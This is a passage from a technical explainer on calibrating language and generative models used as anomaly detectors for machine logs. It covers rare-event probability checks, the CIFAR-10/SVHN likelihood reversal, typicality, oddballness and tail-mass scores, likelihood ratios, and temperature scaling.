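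These results concern confidence in answers, so they are indirect evidence about likelihood detectors. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for tokens, optimising a reward concentrates probability on preferred responses without making them correspondingly more accurate. If so, a team adapting an existing language model to score logs should start from the base version.

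A monitor trained from scratch can also use a loss other than standard log loss, as the Porsche engineers' model did in its second round of training. If that round gives half weight to tokens the old checker marked, the loss for a rare token that the checker always marks is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about half its true frequency.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be calibrated only in their confidence in the top answer. Calibrating the full list of probabilities would require so many separate corrections that they see no reason to expect training to make them all. An alarm usually depends on the probability of a token far down that list.

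### Right on average, wrong in context

Calibration averages over many contexts, so a model can be calibrated overall and still give the wrong probability in each one. Suppose a tenth of the events in a log come from maintenance sessions. Restarts make up 10% of those events and never happen at other times. A model that gives a restart a probability of 1% everywhere is perfectly calibrated for restarts, but it gives the same score to a routine restart during maintenance as to a restart at any other time, which should be impossible.

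Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, measured how large this effect can be in ordinary English. They used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in short passages. At each point, they compared the distribution of guesses with the distribution of words sampled from a model, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common.

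| Compared with human guesses | Average distance | ECE against the actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, sampled 40 times | 0.76 | 0.45 |

GPT-2 is better calibrated than people when measured by ECE, but its distributions are much further from one group of people's than another group's are. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to close the gap. They conclude that researchers should not use ECE for language models. However, ECE measures average calibration over the whole corpus, which GPT-2 does well on, while distance is measured separately in each context. People's guesses are also an imperfect standard because they may not match how often writers use each word.

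ChatGPT, the only model of the three trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did worst on both measures. It also differs from the others in size and training data, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gap comes from post-training. Guesses from 40 people also cannot be used to test probabilities for rare events, because the smallest nonzero share is one in 40, and an alarm limit may be a thousand times lower.

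### Measuring a whole vocabulary

ECE on the top token ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and most tokens occur too rarely to check each one's calibration separately. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared in a test set of 5,000 sentences and another 41% appeared between one and ten times.

Their alternative, Full-ECE, treats every probability in the list as a separate forecast and pools the forecasts of all tokens. With $N$ predictions, it can be written as

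$$\text{Full-ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{(i,v)\in B_m}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[x_i = v] - q_{i,v}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

where $q_{i,v}$ is the probability that prediction $i$ gives to token $v$, $B_m$ holds all the pairs whose probability falls in bin $m$, and the indicator is 1 if the token occurred and 0 if it did not. Each bin thus contributes the difference between the number of tokens that occurred and the number that the probabilities implied.

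Pooling makes the measure less sensitive to the number of bins. When Liu and colleagues varied that number from 5 to 500, the class-wise measure's relative standard deviation was 41% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 45% for one with 7 billion. Full-ECE's was about 8% for both models. They also found that Full-ECE fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, an open language model. This is direct evidence that next-token training improves calibration over the whole distribution, at least on average.

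Full-ECE is weak evidence about rare tokens, because Liu and colleagues used bins of equal width, only ten of them for Baichuan-2. Even with 500 bins, the lowest bin covers all probabilities up to 0.002. Suppose each prediction gives a hundred tokens a probability of one in 100,000, so that one of the hundred should occur in 0.1% of predictions, but one actually occurs in 1%. A monitor with its alarm limit just above that probability would raise ten times as many false alarms from these tokens as the model's probabilities imply. Full-ECE would change by at most 0.018, and it would not change at all if the tokens that occur less often than predicted fall in the same bin.

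Much of a large vocabulary has probabilities in this range. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 78% of the tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, never received a probability above one in 100,000 in the evaluation data. Bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale would separate probabilities of one in 1,000 from those of one in 100,000, but each bin would still need enough events to count.

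### How many predictions a check requires

To check a stated probability $p$, an engineer collects $n$ predictions at that level and counts how often the event occurs. The expected count is $np$. If the predictions are independent and $p$ is small, the standard deviation of the count is about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 20% therefore requires 25 expected occurrences. The number of predictions grows as the probability shrinks:

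| Stated probability | Predictions needed | Time at 100,000 predictions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 36 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 million | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25 million | 250 days |

The table understates how much data is needed. It uses one standard deviation, which covers only about two-thirds of cases. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 occurrences, or 9.6 million predictions. The last column also assumes that the model assigns the event this probability in every prediction. If it does so in only 1% of contexts, the 25 days become almost seven years. Log events also often come in bursts, so 25 occurrences from a single retry loop provide roughly as much information as one.

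Pooling tokens with similar probabilities shortens the wait for enough rare events to check those probabilities, since a single prediction may give each of a hundred tokens a probability near one in 100,000. But the result is an average over those tokens, so underestimating the probability of a harmless status message can cancel out overestimating that of a corrupted field.

Setting an upper limit on an event's probability takes less data than estimating it. If an event never occurs in 300,000 independent predictions, its probability is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This result doesn't show whether the model should have assigned the event a probability of one in 100,000 or one in ten million, a difference of 4.6 nats in surprisal.

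### An artificial language with known probabilities

Researchers can avoid the counting problem by generating data from a source whose probabilities they know. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from random weights on 1.5 million sentences from the web, then treated its output as an artificial language. The true probabilities in this language are known exactly because the network computes the probability of every sequence it can produce.

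They then trained new models, both GPT-2 networks and an LSTM (an older type of sequence model, the one behind DeepLog), on a million sequences sampled from the language, and scored 500,000 fresh ones. For each sequence $x$ they computed

$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ the true one. A negative error means that the model rated the sequence as rarer than it is.

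The models underestimated the probability of most test sequences, and they underestimated rarer sequences more. Any imperfect model underestimates on average, because the error averaged over sequences drawn from the language equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is positive whenever they differ. But the growth of the error with rarity, which is what matters for alarms, does not follow from this result.

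LeBrun and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the error. Too little training was not the cause, because by about the fifth pass over the data a medium-sized GPT-2 had almost exactly the right probabilities for the training sequences, common and rare alike, but still underestimated the test sequences. With fresh samples in every round, up to 30 million sequences in total, the error shrank and then levelled off. Starting from a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text did not remove it either. Small errors adding up over long sequences could not fully explain it, because the error grew faster with length than that would predict.

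Probabilities must sum to one, so the missing probability had to be assigned to other sequences. To find it, LeBrun and colleagues created 15 million damaged sequences by making up to 30 random edits to each test sequence. Each edit swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. The model trained on 30 million sequences gave lightly damaged sequences about the right probability and heavily damaged ones too much. It also overestimated the probability of most strings of randomly chosen tokens.

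For a monitor, this suggests false alarms on rare but normal sequences and weaker alarms on malformed ones. This is an inference, since LeBrun and colleagues did not test a detector. Suppose a rare valid operation has a true surprisal of 20 nats and a corrupted message has one of 30. If the model's errors change these to 23 and 27, the corrupted message still has the higher surprisal, but the gap in which a threshold can separate the two shrinks from 10 nats to 4. A badly corrupted message may still stand out, because its probability can be overestimated and still be very low.

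It is uncertain how far the finding applies to machine logs. The errors were larger in more predictable artificial languages, and logs are very predictable. But the most predictable language in the experiment gave a perplexity of about 12, compared with 1.04 for the Porsche engineers' vehicle messages, so applying the trend to such messages is a long extrapolation. The experiment also scored whole sequences, whereas many monitors score single tokens. The networks were small compared with current chatbots, although a monitor with 400 million parameters is similar in size. LeBrun and colleagues also point out that the test was too easy in one respect, because most of the models had the same architecture as the source they imitated.

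### New software and changed operating modes

The reasons to expect calibration hold only for data like the training data. When a software update or a new operating mode changes how often events occur, the model's probabilities stay the same. For example, an update might make a message more common, from once in 10,000 events to once in 100. If the alarm sounds for any event the model gives a probability below one in 1,000, this message used to cause 10 false alarms per 100,000 events and now causes 1,000. The system can also miss faults. If the update removes a step to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, and a fault brings that step back, no alarm sounds.

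The experiment of LeBrun and colleagues includes a measured example of such a shift, because they also scored real English sentences with the models trained on artificial languages. They made four versions of the language by dividing the source network's logits by a temperature before sampling. A low temperature makes the text more predictable and a high one makes it more varied. The table gives the average perplexity of a medium-sized GPT-2 trained on each version:

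| Temperature of the artificial language | Perplexity on that language | Perplexity on real English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6 | 223.6 |
| 0.85 | 25.4 | 132.6 |
| 1.00 | 75.3 | 106.2 |
| 1.15 | 290.7 | 106.3 |

At a temperature of 0.85, which the main experiments used, perplexity rises about fivefold when the model moves to English. A monitor with a perplexity limit of 50 would have raised few alarms before the move and flagged a large share of normal sentences after it. These figures do not measure calibration error. Part of the rise reflects how hard English is to predict, since even the source network, trained on real English, had a perplexity of 73.8 on it.

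In the bottom row, which is the harder case for an operator, the shift cuts perplexity by almost two-thirds because English is more predictable than the very varied language the model trained on. A perplexity alarm would have gone off less often after the change, even though the model's probabilities came from the wrong language. Fewer alarms after an update are therefore not evidence that the old probabilities still hold.

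Retraining on new records can fairly quickly bring predicted probabilities back in line with observed frequencies for common events. For rare events, checking the retrained model means counting occurrences from zero again. At 100,000 predictions a day, a probability of one in 100,000 takes at least another 25 days to check, so a system updated every month would spend most of its time with rare-event probabilities that nobody has been able to verify.

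## Why an improbable event is not always an abnormal one

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes image models that were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood (the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, that a model gives to a whole input) than they gave new photographs of animals and vehicles. An alarm for low likelihood would therefore have tended to flag the animals and vehicles and miss the house numbers.

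The table gives results for Glow, a network that computes exact densities. They are in bits per dimension, the base-2 surprisal of an image divided by the number of values in it, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Photographs of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

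A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average gap in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image. The same reversal occurred in two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a sequence model predicts tokens. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the reversal occurred in only one direction. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same pattern.

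Better models would remove the reversal if it comes from inaccurate likelihoods. But if it can happen even when the likelihoods are accurate, low probability is the wrong alarm for some anomalies, however well calibrated the model is.

### The most likely sequence can be a fault

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 0.000027 and a surprisal of 10.5 nats. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, with a surprisal of 32.5 nats. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%, far higher than the probability of all heads.

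Suppose a model treats a valve sensor's readings as independent and considers "open" the more likely reading each time. A hundred "open" readings in a row probably mean that the sensor is stuck, but no other sequence of that length has a lower surprisal, so an alarm for high surprisal cannot detect this fault.

The sequences that do occur nearly all belong to the typical set. A sequence of $n$ tokens is in this set if its mean surprisal is close to the entropy $H$, the mean surprisal expected in normal operation:

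$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is 0.325 nats per toss. The all-heads sequence averages 0.105, more than three standard deviations below $H$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with images. They point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, although it gives real photos of house numbers a high likelihood.

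Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a formula that also covers discrete data. If the records come from a distribution $Q$ and the model's distribution is $P$, the average surprisal is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the records is from the model's. The second is the entropy of the records. For a perfect model of the working valve, normal readings have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 0.325. Readings from the stuck sensor have a divergence of 0.105 and an entropy of 0. The stuck sensor's readings are further from the model, but their total is lower because they never vary.

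House numbers are simpler images than photographs of animals, which fits this account. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested the effect of simplicity directly in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019). A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and its lowest to random noise. The likelihood of the noise rose steadily as they averaged it over larger blocks. They also found that an image's compressed file size closely predicted its likelihood, with correlations stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood did.

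In machine monitoring, the faults to worry about are therefore those that make a record simpler, such as a frozen sensor or a hung process that sends only its regular status message. It is less clear how common the problem is outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, a 2026 paper, assumes in its title that the reversal is rare in tables of measurements.

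### How much of the problem is the model's fault

Many researchers took the reversal as a sign that the models were badly calibrated. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argued in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a failed outlier test does not show this. They used the same kind of model but tested its prediction errors instead of its likelihoods. If a model has learned the structure of normal images, its errors on them should be uncorrelated from pixel to pixel, while its errors on unfamiliar images should retain some structure.

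With a pixel-by-pixel model trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood test had an AUROC of 0.16 on house numbers, far worse than chance, while the test on prediction errors reached 0.83. When Wang and colleagues replaced the neural network with a multivariate normal distribution, the two tests had AUROCs of 0.02 and 0.95. The reversal therefore cannot be specific to deep networks.

This does not prove that the networks were calibrated, because the test does not compare probabilities with frequencies. The test also depends on differences in texture. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different kinds of objects, the test on the pixel-by-pixel model's errors scored only 0.58.

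There is also evidence that inaccurate models contribute to the reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if no house number could ever be a CIFAR-10 photograph, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability, and real models do not come close to that. Choi and colleagues trained five models separately and scored each image by the mean of its five log-likelihoods minus their variance. The score detected house numbers well, although by the researchers' own analysis it should not be able to tell whether an input is typical. It worked because the log-likelihoods varied more between models for unfamiliar images, so part of the likelihood a model gives to such an image depends on the particular training run.

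Better models might therefore reduce the problem, but they cannot remove it, because it occurs in the stuck valve sensor example even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

### Densities depend on units, and token probabilities on tokens

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general argument about continuous data. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, rewriting measurements in an equivalent form should not change which ones count as anomalies, but density-based alarms violate this principle.

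A fan illustrates why. One engineer records the time $T$ of each revolution and another records the frequency $f = 1/T$. The two numbers carry the same information, but their densities differ:

$$p_f(f) = p_T(T)\left|\frac{dT}{df}\right| = p_T(T)\,T^2$$

Suppose that $T$, the time a fan takes to complete one revolution, has a density of 0.5 per second at one second and 0.01 per second at ten seconds. Slow revolutions then look 50 times as unusual as fast ones. In terms of frequency, the densities are 0.5 per hertz for the fast revolutions and 1 per hertz for the slow ones, so the fast revolutions look more unusual. An engineer who models time and one who models frequency can therefore disagree about which revolutions are more unusual, even if both have a perfect model of the same fan.

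Le Lan and Dinh prove that transforming the data can produce almost any ranking of data points by density. For any strictly positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a reversible transformation can make the density equal the score. Typicality tests fail too, because another transformation makes the density the same everywhere. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

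These transformations are deliberately contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh do not claim that engineers use them. They argue that every sensor and file format already imposes some transformation, usually one chosen without anomalies in mind.

The proof does not apply to tokens, because a token has a probability rather than a density. A density is a probability per unit, so it changes when the scale is stretched, but renaming tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens is itself arbitrary and can have an effect similar to stretching the scale.

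If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a token's surprisal exceeds 6.9 nats, its response to a four-digit session number with 10,000 equally likely values depends on how the number is parsed and tokenized. If the whole number is one token, its surprisal is 9.2 nats and every session raises an alarm. If each digit is a token, each has a surprisal of 2.3 nats and no session raises an alarm. If the parser replaces the number with an asterisk, it adds no surprisal. The number's total surprisal is the same in the first two cases, so a sum over the whole message would not change, but a maximum or an average would, and most monitors use one of those.

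### Errors that better probabilities would not fix

In *LogNEO*, Eje, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an anomaly detector on GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 normal sequences from a real log, HDFS, first to predict the next event and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for having the correct event among its top predictions. The detector flags a sequence if any event falls outside the five it ranks most likely, out of the log's 11 event types. It found 98.5% of the anomalous sequences, and 87.5% of the sequences it flagged were anomalous.

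Eje and colleagues then inspected 50 false alarms and 50 missed anomalies by hand:

| Error | Cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Rare but valid operation, such as an emergency recovery of data blocks | 62% |
| False alarm | Parser gave two different messages the same template | 28% |
| False alarm | Random variation in the model's output in borderline cases | 10% |
| Miss | Normal event types with abnormal values, such as a wrong block count | 71% |
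| Miss | Failure event that was among the five most likely | 29% |

The sample is small and covers one log. The shares must also be approximate, because 71% of 50 is not a whole number. Still, calibration would have prevented few of these errors. An emergency recovery is rare, so an accurate model gives it a low probability. The wrong block counts never reached the model, because the parser had removed the numbers. The 29% of misses in the last row are partly due to the alarm rule, which accepts nearly half of all event types at every step. Eje and colleagues suggest varying the number of accepted events with the entropy of the prediction.

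Faults in the training data also cause misses. Suppose an error message never appears in healthy operation, but an undetected fault put it into 1% of the training records at a particular point. A perfectly calibrated model gives the message a probability of 0.01 there, which is a surprisal of 4.6 nats and below an alarm limit of 6.9. A badly calibrated model that underestimated this probability twentyfold would have caught the fault. Training longer or on more of the same records only makes the model's estimate of the fault's frequency more precise. The Porsche engineers' recordings carried this risk because they contained unidentified anomalies.

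A fault can also make its own continuation look normal, because each event's probability depends on the events before it. In the pump log from the first section, "Pressure sensor lost" had a probability of 0.002. If the controller repeats the message every second until someone replaces the sensor, the model may soon give each repetition a probability of 0.95. Surprisal would then fall from 6.2 nats for the first message to 0.05 for later ones. A monitor that restarts just after the first message would detect nothing unusual. With a context of ten events, as in DeepLog, the model's input contains no events from normal operation after ten repetitions.

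Gradual faults may never produce a surprising token. If a pressure reading falls by one unit a minute, every value is close to the one before it and therefore likely. This follows from how conditional probabilities work, and language models that fall into repetition loops behave similarly, but an operator cannot infer from this how many real faults a monitor would miss. Simple precautions are to keep an alarm active until someone clears it and to retain fixed limits on the readings, since those limits do not depend on context.

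### Scores that take the alternatives into account

Every deal in bridge has a probability of about one in $5 \times 10^{28}$, yet an ordinary deal surprises nobody, because every other deal was just as improbable. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) uses this example to argue that a detector should compare an event's probability with those of the alternatives.

Tail mass does this by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that were no more likely than the observed token $x$:

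$$r(x) = \sum_{v \,:\, q_v \le q_x} q_v$$

If the model has next-token calibration, at most a share $\alpha$ of normal events have a tail mass of $\alpha$ or less. To prove this, take any list of probabilities that the model outputs and consider the tokens whose tail mass is at most $\alpha$. If there are none, the share is zero. Otherwise, let $m$ be the most likely of them. Since none of these tokens is more likely than $m$, their total probability is at most the tail mass $r(m)$, which is at most $\alpha$. Because the model is calibrated, this total is also how often one of these tokens occurs when the model outputs that list.

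The bound holds for every list, so it still holds when a system changes its operating mode, and it does not depend on vocabulary size. A probability threshold has neither advantage. But the proof of the bound assumes that the total probability of the rare tokens is correct, and evidence of calibration is weakest for that part of the distribution.

Graliński and colleagues propose a different score, oddballness, which adds up how much more likely the other tokens were:

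$$\xi(x) = \sum_v \max(0,\ q_v - q_x)$$

It is 0 for the most likely token and approaches 1 for a very unlikely token when most of the probability lies on a few others. A third option is surprisal minus entropy, which applies the idea of typicality to one token at a time:

$$d(x) = -\log q_x + \sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

The table compares these scores in the earlier situations A (probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005) and B (a hundred tokens at 0.01 each), and in a new situation C, where the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and a hundred others 0.001 each.

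| | Rare token in A | Any token in B | Any rare token in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (nats) | 5.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Tail mass | 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Oddballness | 0.99 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Surprisal minus entropy (nats) | 5.27 | 0 | 6.12 |
| How often such a token occurs | 0.5% | 100% | 10% |

All three alternatives correctly score the event in B as ordinary. Surprisal minus entropy still goes wrong in C, where it scores a 10% event higher than the 0.5% event in A. If the model is calibrated, this score averages zero in every situation, but its spread varies, so a single alarm threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates from one situation to another.

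Tail mass also has a weakness, because it ignores how much probabilities differ. If one of the hundred tokens in B had a probability of 0.0099 and the rest shared the remainder equally, that token's tail mass would drop from 1 to 0.0099. A limit of 0.01 would flag it, although it is almost exactly as likely as each of the others and its oddballness would be only 0.01.

Oddballness also comes with a limit on false alarms. Subtracting it from 1 gives

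$$1 - \xi(x) = \sum_v \min(q_v,\ q_x)$$

which is never less than the tail mass, because it contains every term of the tail mass and adds $q_x$ for each likelier token. With a calibrated model, an oddballness of 0.99 or more therefore occurs in at most 1% of normal events.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors in text, much of it by language learners. The measure was F0.5, a version of the F-measure that gives more weight to precision. They used Mistral 7B and chose the threshold for each method on labelled development data:

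| Test set | Top-k | Probability | Oddballness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 38.6 | 41.9 | 46.6 |
| German | 28.6 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| English (FCE) | 31.6 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| English (REALEC) | 28.1 | 31.1 | 32.1 |
| Italian | 24.6 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Swedish | 33.9 | 36.1 | 38.9 |

Oddballness was best on every set, though sometimes by only about one point. Its best thresholds also varied less, from 0.79 to 0.95, while those for probability ranged from 0.00006 to 0.003. A designer could therefore reuse an oddballness threshold on a new system more safely. But a threshold of 0.79 only guarantees that a calibrated model flags at most 21% of normal tokens. A proofreader may accept that rate, but a control room would need a threshold much closer to 1. Detectors trained to find errors did far better, and the best reached 72.9 on FCE.

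None of these single-token scores can detect the stuck valve sensor, because "open" is always the most likely reading. A typicality test over the whole sequence does detect it, because it raises an alarm when the mean surprisal is too low as well as too high. Wang and colleagues found that testing in both directions raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it for photographs of faces from 0.88 to 0.77. The test's result also doesn't depend on the order of events. Ninety "open" readings followed by ten "closed" ones have exactly the expected mean surprisal, even if the valve has just failed shut. Testing only the last ten readings would reveal the failure.

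### Comparing two explanations

A likelihood ratio compares the model of normal operation, $p$, with a reference model, $r$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log r(x) - \log p(x)$$

A high ratio means the reference explains the record better than the model does. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the incoming records cancels out of the average, so simple records no longer have a built-in advantage. Le Lan and Dinh note that changing the units does not affect the ratio, because it scales both densities by the same factor.

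The result depends on the reference model. If the reference for the valve sensor gives "open" and "closed" equal probability, all sequences of 100 readings are equally likely under it, and the ratio ranks them as surprisal alone would. A better reference for a stuck sensor repeats the previous reading with a probability of 0.99. It makes a hundred "open" readings about 7,000 times as likely as the normal model does. For a sequence with ten isolated "closed" readings, the log-probability is 61 nats higher under the normal model. The ratio catches the fault because the engineer guessed that a stuck sensor would repeat its reading.

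Serrà and colleagues avoid such a specific guess by using a general file compressor as the reference. A compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits for an image in effect gives it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so their score is the trained model's surprisal in bits minus the compressed size. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The method assumes that the compressor describes anomalies better than the trained model does, which can be false. When Wang and colleagues used it with a pixel-by-pixel model to tell CIFAR-10 images from those in another collection of photographs, the AUROC was 0.39.

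If the reference is an accurate model of what the system does when it is faulty, the ratio leads directly to the probability of a fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault} \mid x)}{P(\text{normal} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{normal})} \times \frac{r(x)}{p(x)}$$

An event with a probability of one in 100,000 in both normal and faulty operation leaves the odds of a fault unchanged, even though its surprisal is 11.5 nats. An event with a probability of 10% in normal operation and 90% during a fault has a surprisal of only 2.3 nats but multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. Estimating $r$ accurately requires records of faults, which most operators who choose a likelihood detector do not have.

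## How temperature scaling and related corrections work

A trained model is sometimes overconfident by a similar amount in most of its predictions. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature $T$. It is the simplest form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's output probabilities without changing its weights. Engineers can use it on both supervised and likelihood detectors. It never changes how a supervised detector with two verdicts ranks events, but it can change which events a likelihood detector scores highest.

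### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the trained model on a calibration set of records it did not train on. For each prediction, save the logits $z_i$ and the correct answer $y_i$.
2. Find the temperature with the lowest log loss on those predictions:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \operatorname{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

3. In use, divide every new list of logits by $\hat T$ before the softmax.

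Unlike a supervised detector, a likelihood detector doesn't need a calibration set that someone has labeled. The correct answer is the token that came next, so any held-out record can be used. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature below 1 makes them less equal. A designer who has only the probabilities can raise each to the power $1/T$ and rescale them to sum to one, which gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$.

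Guo and colleagues introduced the method to neural network calibration in 2017. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the statistician David Cox had already used the same single multiplier in 1958 to test whether forecasts of yes-or-no events were calibrated. If the best multiplier was below 1, the forecast probabilities varied too much.

This example uses ten verdicts from an invented supervised detector. The logit gap is the logit of the chosen verdict minus the logit of the other verdict.

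| Logit gap | Verdicts | Right | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Trying several temperatures gives these losses:

| Temperature | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.636 | 0.539 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.562 |

The best temperature is about 2.24. It brings the confidence of the confident verdicts close to their true accuracy, but it worsens the calibration of the doubtful ones, whose original confidence of 0.73 was nearly right. The single wrong verdict with a gap of 4 accounts for 63% of the log loss at $T = 1$, so it largely determines the result.

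Fitting a correction with log loss can repair a model that was already trained on log loss. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the original training. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, its log loss on test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Its probabilities were getting worse even as it chose the right class more often. A single parameter fitted on fresh data is unlikely to overfit in the same way.

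### What the fitted temperature matches

Mattei and Loureiro work with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$. They show that the log loss $L$ is convex in $\beta$, so a search cannot get stuck at a false minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. The slope of the loss also shows what the fit achieves:

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(\text{observed mean surprisal} - \text{expected mean surprisal}\bigr)$$

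The expected surprisal is the mean entropy of the model's predictions, which is the average surprisal they would have if the probabilities were right. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the expected and observed surprisal are equal. In the example with ten verdicts, the expected surprisal at $T = 1$ is 0.287 nats and the observed surprisal is 0.636 nats. At $T = 2.24$ both are 0.514 nats.

Matching this average does not make the probabilities of rare tokens accurate. Suppose a model always gives three tokens these probabilities:

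| Token | Model's probability | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90000 | 0.90038 |
| Less common | 0.09999 | 0.09952 |
| Rare | 0.00001 | 0.00010 |

The rare token occurs ten times as often as the model's probability implies. The observed and expected surprisals are still equal, because tiny errors in the other two probabilities offset this large error. The best temperature is therefore 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

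A temperature other than 1 changes small probabilities by much larger factors than large ones. With two outcomes, a temperature of 1.1 lowers a probability of 0.9 only to 0.88, but it multiplies a probability of one in 10,000 by 2.3 and one in a million by 3.5. Common events mostly determine the best temperature, but it has its largest relative effect on the rare events that trigger alarms.

### A calibration set without errors

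If every top prediction in the calibration set is right, a lower temperature always reduces the log loss. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature then tends to zero, where the model gives its top choice a probability of 1. That probability is appropriate if the right answer is certain. More often, the calibration set was too small to include a mistake, and the correction makes an overconfident model more overconfident.

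Sets on which the detector makes no mistakes can easily arise in monitoring. A detector that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 independent records. If the set contains no faults, a detector that calls everything normal makes no mistakes, however large the set. For a likelihood detector, though, a mistake is any observed token other than the one the model rated most likely, so even a few minutes of varied normal traffic will usually include some.

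Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to allow only temperatures of 1 or more, so that scaling can never raise confidence, but this also prevents it from correcting an underconfident model. The other is to soften the labels slightly, as if the data included a little contrary evidence. A common rule for a calibration set with $N$ normal records and no faults sets the target fault probability to $1/(N+2)$ instead of 0. If the detector has a confidence of 0.982 on each of 50 normal records, the fitted temperature is then 1.02 instead of zero, and the confidence becomes 0.981.

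### When scaling changes the order of alarms

A supervised detector that classifies records as normal or faulty computes the probability of a fault from the difference between two logits. Temperature scaling divides every difference by the same positive number $T$, which keeps the records in the same order and leaves the ROC curve unchanged. With $T = 2$, a fault probability of 0.05 becomes 0.19, so an alarm limit of 0.19 after scaling flags the same records as a limit of 0.05 did before. But if the operator leaves the limit at 0.05, the detector flags every record whose original fault probability was above 0.0028.

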